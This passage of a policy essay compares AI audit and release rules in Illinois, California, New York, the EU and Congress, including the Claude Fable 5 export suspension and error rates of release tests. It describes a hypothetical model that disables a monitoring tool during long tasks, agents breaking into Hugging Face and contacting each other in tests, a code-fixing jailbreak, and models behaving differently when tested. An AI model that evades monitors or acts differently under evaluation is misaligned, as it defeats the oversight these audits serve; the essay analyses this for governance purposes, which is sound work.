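AB 1405's rules on independence are more specific than those in Illinois. Auditors may not have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and may not audit their own work. The second rule would probably stop Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI debug models during training, from auditing that part of OpenAI's work. People who had relevant responsibilities at the company in the past 12 months cannot join the audit team. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for the audited company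 for 12 months after the audit, but the final text bars them only during it. The state can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

New York's governor negotiated amendments to the RAISE Act with lawmakers and signed them on 27 March 2026, giving the act its final form, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe in detail how they handle the same ten matters that the Illinois law covers, and to comply with what they write. The penalties also match those in Illinois, but New York has to discover violations without an auditor's help. When a developer releases a model, it must state how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing the risks, and it could comply by stating that none did.

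### The EU's outside evaluators

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to let outsiders test their riskiest models. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the final version kept this requirement despite earlier talk of removing it. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way, and following the Code is one way for a company to show that it meets them.

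The Code is closer than any of the state laws to what S. 2938 would require. Signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each EU-wide risk, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model. A company may skip outside testing only if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

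The similarity exemption seems the weaker of the two. It depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can behave very differently when nobody tells them to misbehave. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A developer could probably have found benchmarks on which the two models scored similarly. A developer that claims similar safety should at least run both models on the same propensity tests.

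The exemption for a shortage of evaluators is harder to avoid, because there is a shortage. But it could reward companies that don't look hard for an evaluator. The European think tank interface proposed allowing the exemption only after a four-week search, and said the AI Office should accredit new evaluators. It also argued that requiring outside assessment by default would give them the certainty they need to enter the market. This argument is persuasive, because few people will start an evaluation company if potential customers can cite the shortage to avoid hiring one.

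The main requirements compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Volunteers | Companies that order an audit of compliance with state law | Nobody has to be | Signatories, for models that may pose EU-wide risks |
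| Against what | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Methods the assessor proposes | State law | No audit standard | The Code's list of risks, through fresh tests |
| By whom | Third party the developer hires | Organisation the state designates | Registered auditor | No auditor | Qualified independent evaluator |
| How often | Yearly from 2028 | No set interval | No set interval | Never | For each model, unless exempt |
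| Who sees the report | Public and state, with redactions | Not specified | The audited company | Public learns how far outsiders took part in risk assessments | AI Office |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Assessor can lose its designation | Auditor can lose its registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the Act's other duties | None in the Code; AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

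### One developer under two regimes

An invented developer, Larkspur, has revenue of $2 billion. Its new model switches off a monitoring tool in 1% of tasks that last more than four hours, but in only 1 in 100,000 shorter tasks. Customers give it 50,000 long tasks a month, so this happens about 500 times a month without Larkspur knowing. In its framework, Larkspur commits to 1,000 test runs of up to half an hour each before release, and those runs had a 99% chance of missing the behavior.

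Under the Illinois law, the auditor confirms that Larkspur did the 1,000 runs, that the logs match the published result and that the right executive approved the release, and so reports that Larkspur substantially complied. The public can read the report, but it doesn't contain the 1%, because nobody has measured it.

The Illinois auditor might still come across the problem in Larkspur's records. The framework has to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If staff gave the model 2,000 long tasks during the year, the logs would contain about 20 incidents. The auditor would probably find out if Larkspur had noticed them and done nothing, but if Larkspur's monitor had missed them, the auditor would have to find them by searching the transcripts, which it would have no clear duty to do.

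Under the EU Code, an outside evaluator tests the model for loss of control. With 300 different long tasks, the evaluator would expect three incidents and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Three incidents would give an estimated rate of 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. With 40 long tasks, the chance of seeing any incident falls to about 33%. An evaluator who used only half-hour tasks would most likely miss the problem, as Larkspur did. These figures assume that the model behaves during testing as it does for customers. If Larkspur successfully claimed that the model was similar to its previous one, nobody outside the company would test it.

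So the Code's requirements could reveal the misbehaviour, but those of the Illinois law probably would not. The finding under the Code would go to the AI Office, however, whereas the Illinois report, though less informative, is posted on a public website.

Compliance checks and fresh testing would work better together, because the checks would make the testing more reliable. Suppose Larkspur's framework promised that an outside assessor would run 300 long tasks on every new model. The Illinois auditor would check that this had happened, Larkspur would have to publish a summary of the results, and breaking the promise could lead to a penalty. It would be hard to get Larkspur to make this promise, though, because a vaguer framework exposes it to less risk.

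### Voluntary standards

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit whose staff judged Gemini's answers in the secure-enclave trial, has proposed four assurance levels that show how much confidence an audit deserves. They run roughly like this:

1. The auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. Its conclusions are sound only if the company has been open with it.
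2. The auditor sees more private material and looks at the organisation as a whole, so it can check the company's claims against internal evidence.
3. The auditor has enough access, for long enough, to rule out most ways in which the company might be misleading it.
4. The auditor verifies the company's claims continuously and could detect determined deception. Governments might rely on such an audit to enforce a treaty.

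Most outside assessments so far have been close to level 1, though METR's work inside Anthropic has some features of level 2. An auditor at level 1 could conclude that Larkspur's published tests were genuine. At level 2, an auditor might compare those tests with how people use the model and notice that no test lasted more than half an hour. Higher levels mainly protect against dishonesty, but Larkspur's problem is that its tests measured the wrong thing, even though it was open about them.

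The levels are useful because the word "audit" covers all of them. Illinois could easily improve its law by requiring each report to state its level of assurance. The law gives auditors enough access for an audit near level 2, but they could satisfy most of its wording by reading documents for a few weeks.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has set minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. An evaluator should be free to reach its own conclusions, have enough access to support them and disclose the terms it worked under. When a developer offers poor terms, an evaluator can point to this shared standard instead of negotiating alone. If all members insist on the right to publish, a developer can't avoid that condition by switching from one member to another, though it can still hire a firm outside the group. The conditions also don't specify which tasks to use,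 so an evaluation could meet all of them and still use only half-hour tasks.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the nearest deadline of the voluntary commitments. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The accord has no legal force, so a company that misses the deadline faces criticism but no fine.

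The accord's auditors will start a year before Illinois requires any, and their first contracts may influence what people expect from an AI audit. An auditor hired to review internal controls would most likely do a compliance check. With little extra effort, companies could also have the auditor hire an evaluator to run new tests and attach the results. Without those tests, the accord could produce six clean reports that add no information about how often the companies' models misbehave.

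### Objections to audit laws

Critics worry that compliance audits become box-ticking, and the Illinois law partly supports this worry. A developer that wants clean audits has a reason to write "we will test models as appropriate", which is almost impossible to break, rather than "we will run 300 long tasks on every model", which is easy to break. The Act lets developers revise their frameworks at any time, but they must publish material changes and a justification within 30 days.

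Even so, compliance checks can catch failures that matter. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff found a message board used by agents but saw no need to stop the test. If the company's framework had required staff to stop any test in which isolated agents made contact, an auditor would have had to record a material deviation, and managers might have thought harder before continuing. Publishing each framework also lets outsiders see which developers make specific promises. The remedy for vague frameworks is to keep auditing and add a few specific duties to the law, such as a minimum number of long test runs.

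The cost looks manageable. A $3 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold 0.6% of its revenue, and the leading developers a much smaller share. Qualified people are scarcer than money. If ten companies qualified and each audit occupied four specialists for three months, the audits would need ten person-years of work a year. METR has six people at Anthropic, so this would be a noticeable share of the world's supply if the auditors came from the groups that now test models.

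Accountants could do some of the auditing. They are used to checking whether a company followed its procedures, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants rely on their own profession's rules for much of what it requires. Evaluators could then spend their time on new tests. California has also told its agency to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements, and Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal law if Congress passes one. Both provisions should reduce how often a developer pays for the same work.

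A more serious concern is that people will read "substantially complied" as "safe". Larkspur could advertise its clean audit while its model switched off monitoring tools 500 times a month. A hospital might well choose Larkspur over a competitor that had accurately reported a 0.5% incident rate. California requires its agency to state that registering an auditor is not an endorsement. This is a sensible requirement, but the hospital is unlikely to see the statement.

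Without an audit, the hospital would have only Larkspur's word, and published reports at least describe the method. But the description helps only readers who get that far. Every audit report should state on its first page whether the auditor ran the model, how many times and for how long. For Larkspur, the page would read "no runs by the auditor; the company's longest test lasted 30 minutes", which readers would be much less likely to mistake for proof of safety.

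The last common objection is that laws may lock in weak standards. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying the field lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She predicted questionable audits that would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition urged the committee to pass the bill, comparing AI audits to financial ones and saying that businesses would not work without audited financial statements.

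Bennett was testifying for an industry that opposes the law, but she is right about the standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few are generally accepted yet for advanced AI. Financial auditors can check a company's cash against its bank's records, but nobody keeps an equivalent record of how often a model should misbehave. Whatever the first few auditors do may therefore become the accepted practice, and the companies paying them have an interest in keeping it undemanding. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, which will bring in knowledge but also the companies' interest in undemanding standards.

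Making the rules easy to change is better protection than waiting to require audits until standards improve. Waiting would not necessarily produce better standards, because few people will develop auditing methods that nobody has to use. Clear standards would not guarantee honest audits either, since Gujarat's auditors had legal limits to measure against and still gave false readings. None of the state laws names a particular benchmark, so none would still require a test like SWE-bench Verified after it was withdrawn, and SB 813 requires the state to review its criteria regularly. Illinois requires only a yearly report that recommends any updates to its Act, and the first is not due until January 2029. If the early audits are weak, the state will probably have accepted at least one round before anyone proposes a fix.

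## What a test result leads to

Under S. 2938, a bad test result would not stop a release, because developers comply by taking part in the Energy Department's programme and handing over material on request. The bill sets no maximum incident rate or safety criteria, and it does not require an official to approve a release.

Some press reports made the bill sound much stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said that a model could not go to consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". The mistake is understandable because the bill asks the Secretary to recommend certification and licensing rules, but no model could fail under those rules until Congress enacted them.

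The wording still leaves one way for a release to stall. A developer must "participate in the program", but the U.S. Senate text does not define when participation is complete. If the developer only has to enroll and hand over material, it could release its model the next day. But if the department has to finish its tests first, it could delay the release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for testing.

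### Data first, rules later

The sponsors want to gather evidence before setting rules. Hawley said the tests would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", and the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which supports the bill, describes it as a way to build understanding now so that the government can act later. This order makes sense because nobody has good data on how often advanced systems cause serious incidents in ordinary use, so a legal limit such as 1 incident in 100,000 uses would be a guess. Developers also have less reason to hide a bad result if it cannot block a release.

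If the department discovered in its fourth month that a model readily helped people make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and Congress, but it could not delay the release. The plan for Congress must include options for "scenarios of imminent concern", but Congress would have to turn those options into law.

Other critics think the bill already goes too far. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concedes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate, but argues that requiring developers to supply information, under threat of a penalty, creates a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to turn into active regulation. Calling it de facto regulation is fair, because withholding material for a year would cost a developer at least $365 million. But active regulation is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law, and without one the programme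 ends after seven years.

### Decision rules on offer

Several other proposals would let the government stop a model, and the European Union can already do so.

| Rule | What triggers action | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Developer fails to take part or hand over material | Not specified | Fine of at least $1 million a day; no deployment until the developer complies |
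| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a covered model, or of a substantially modified one | National Security Agency (NSA) | Developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Order to suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Order to halt release or use |
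| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act, or serious concern about an EU-wide risk | European Commission | Demand to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine for refusing |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and it could extend the review by another 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

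This deadline stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could also let a dangerous model go on sale because the NSA was short of staff. A developer might gain by answering the agency's questions slowly. The law could prevent that by not counting the time the agency spends waiting for an answer.

Gottheimer's bill has no published pass mark. The NSA would examine what a model can do and recommend any changes it thought necessary, so two models with the same incident rate could face quite different conditions. Gottheimer said the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

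The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary an emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors from both parties in November. The emergency power covers development and internal use, which S. 2938's ban on deployment does not. But the Secretary could use it only after someone had noticed an imminent catastrophe, so the Hugging Face break-in, though serious, would probably not have qualified.

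U.S. Congress' *The Frontier Act* (2026) also defines "deploy" more practically than S. 2938, because it excludes giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. S. 2938 has no such exception, so a developer that had not yet complied would arguably break the law by letting a private assessor test its model.

Anthropic's draft bill sets the most specific threshold for halting a model and gives the government the narrowest power to do it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of that kind to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

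The draft's threshold, as Baker Botts describes it, specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 million a year. A near-certain loss of $900 million is 90 times that expected loss, yet only the first risk could justify a halt, and only if a judge thought 1 in 1,000 was likely enough. The data S. 2938 would collect might help a judge decide such a case, but someone would still have to choose the minimum probability that justifies a halt.

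*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a plan in September to let the government block a model it judged unsafe. The company could then challenge the decision in federal court, and any delay there would hurt the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the model could stay on sale until the government persuaded a judge, so the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

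In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may first open a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider offers during it. A provider that ignores a demand risks the same fine as one that refuses to cooperate with an evaluation. The Act sets no incident rate above which a model must come off the market, so the Commission would have to justify each decision using the facts of that case.

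### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a model off the market without any of these rules. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

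The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a trusted government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon.

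Most of the public account of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it look trivial. The government may have known more than it disclosed. It had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with UK AISI and private testers, but no rule connected those tests to a decision about release. The order came only after hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

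The government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the remaining restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although an executive order signed four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory approval of new models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side described the technical changes, so other developers could not learn from the case what they would have to fix.

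The legal basis was doubtful. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters are common in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

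Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main weaknesses. First, one of the provisions that the department cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. (The department also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.)

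The second weakness is that letting someone use Fable may not count as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

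The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, yet giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export under the rules. The essay's reading seems the better one, though no court had ruled on it when the essay appeared. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question open until the government sends another such letter.

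The case affected other developers too. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

Anthropic said it supported the government having the power to block models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that every model has one and that this standard would stop nearly all new releases.

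None of the American proposals would clearly have covered what happened. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have reviewed Fable before release, but a jailbreak found later does not modify the model, so it would not trigger another review. A narrow jailbreak would probably not meet the FRONTIER Act's standard or the one in Anthropic's draft. Under S. 2938, the department could have asked Anthropic for more material but could not have taken the model down.

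### The errors a release rule would make

Any rule that blocks models based on a test will block some acceptable models and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models (5%) are unacceptably risky, and a test flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 risky models and 95 acceptable ones, so only 30% of the 135 flagged models are risky. It clears 865 models, of which 10, or 1.2%, are risky.

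Most flags are wrong because acceptable models far outnumber risky ones. If 20% of models were risky, 67% of flags would be right, but if only 1% were, about 7% would be. Nobody knows the true share of risky models, which depends on what lawmakers call unacceptable.

Officials can change the balance by moving the threshold. To see how, assume that the test gives each model a risk score and that the scores of risky and acceptable models follow two bell curves of equal width. The rates above imply that the averages of the two curves are 2.12 standard deviations apart. Sliding the threshold along them gives:

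| Score needed for a flag | Risky models flagged, of 50 | Acceptable models flagged, of 950 | Flagged models that are risky | Cleared models that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 271 | 15% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| High | 26 | 18 | 59% | 2.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 14 more risky models and wrongly flags 77 more acceptable ones, or about 5.5 wrong flags for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 25 wrong flags for each extra catch. The low threshold is therefore worth choosing only if releasing a risky model does more than about 25 times as much harm as holding back an acceptable one. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but is probably not true of one that sometimes exceeds its permissions in office software.

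By comparison, a rule of suspending every model with a known jailbreak would flag all 1,000 models if Anthropic is right about the industry. Only 5% of the flags would be correct, the same share as if officials had picked models at random.

A second test would help more than moving the threshold. If officials retested the 135 flagged models with an equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 32 risky models and 9 or 10 acceptable ones would fail both times. About 77% of the models still flagged would be risky, but the two tests together would miss 18 risky models instead of 10. In practice the gain would be smaller, because tests with similar scenarios tend to produce the same errors.

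The real number of models is also far smaller than 1,000. If developers released 20 covered models a year, officials could expect one to be risky and the test to flag two or three. After ten years they would have seen about ten risky models, too few to measure the test's accuracy well. They would also often not know which models were risky.

The law would also have to assign the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is an incident rate of 1% and the budget allows 300 runs. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the limit, the model fails after a single incident. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail 78% of the time. If the government must instead show with the same confidence that the model is above the limit, it needs at least seven incidents. A model with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, would then pass about 60% of the time. More runs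 would make both errors less likely, but any affordable test would leave some models that can't be shown to be either above or below the limit, and these would fail if the burden is on the developer and pass if it is on the government.

### Should release depend on a measured rate?

A published limit would have clear advantages over a private letter. Developers could plan for it, and officials would find it harder to punish a company they disliked or excuse one they favoured. The limit would also apply to a developer that ignored its own bad test results. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, but a company under more financial pressure might have released it.

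A limit also gives developers a reason to look good on the test. They could train against scenarios like those in the test, keep poor records of their own incidents, or submit a model repeatedly until it passed. If the test misses a risky model 20% of the time, that model has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. The law would therefore have to count every attempt and require developers to explain what they changed between attempts. The best argument for leaving a pass mark out of S. 2938 for now is that developers would have less reason to distort the first few years of data if nothing depended on the results. They would still have some reason, since they know that Congress may use the data to write stricter rules later.

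Delaying a model's release for review has drawbacks. If a developer replaces its model every four months, a 60-day review takes up half of that time. Customers wait longer for improvements, including security teams that would use the model to find and fix flaws. Critics of the Fable suspension said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. A government could shorten the delay by weeks if reviewers started on a near-final version.

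Blocking a release does not address the risk from a model that the developer already uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the break-in. A failed test could even prolong the danger if the company kept using the model for its own research while trying to fix it. A rule could instead set conditions on the internal use of any model that fails, such as stricter isolation and outside monitoring.

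Updates are harder to handle. If every update needs a new test, and the test wrongly flags an acceptable model 10% of the time, a model updated monthly has a 72% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once within a year. If only a "substantial modification" needs a new test, as in the American AI Security Act, developers will have a reason to describe their changes as small. One solution is to run a short automated test on every update and do a full review only when the results change noticeably.

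A limit of "1%" also means little without a named test, since GPT-6 Astra's rate of attempted attacks ranged from 0.4% to 52% in UK AISI's simulations. A law that named the test would soon be out of date, but letting an agency choose the test would give that agency much of the power to decide what passes.

These problems are a stronger argument against an automatic ban than against milder consequences. A high rate could first lead to a second test by a different assessor, then to release only to selected customers under close monitoring, and to a ban only if the danger was severe and the developer could not reduce it. The government had already taken a middle step like this when it reopened Mythos 5 to a few American organisations on 26 June. A law could set out these steps in advance, the evidence each requires, and a right of appeal.
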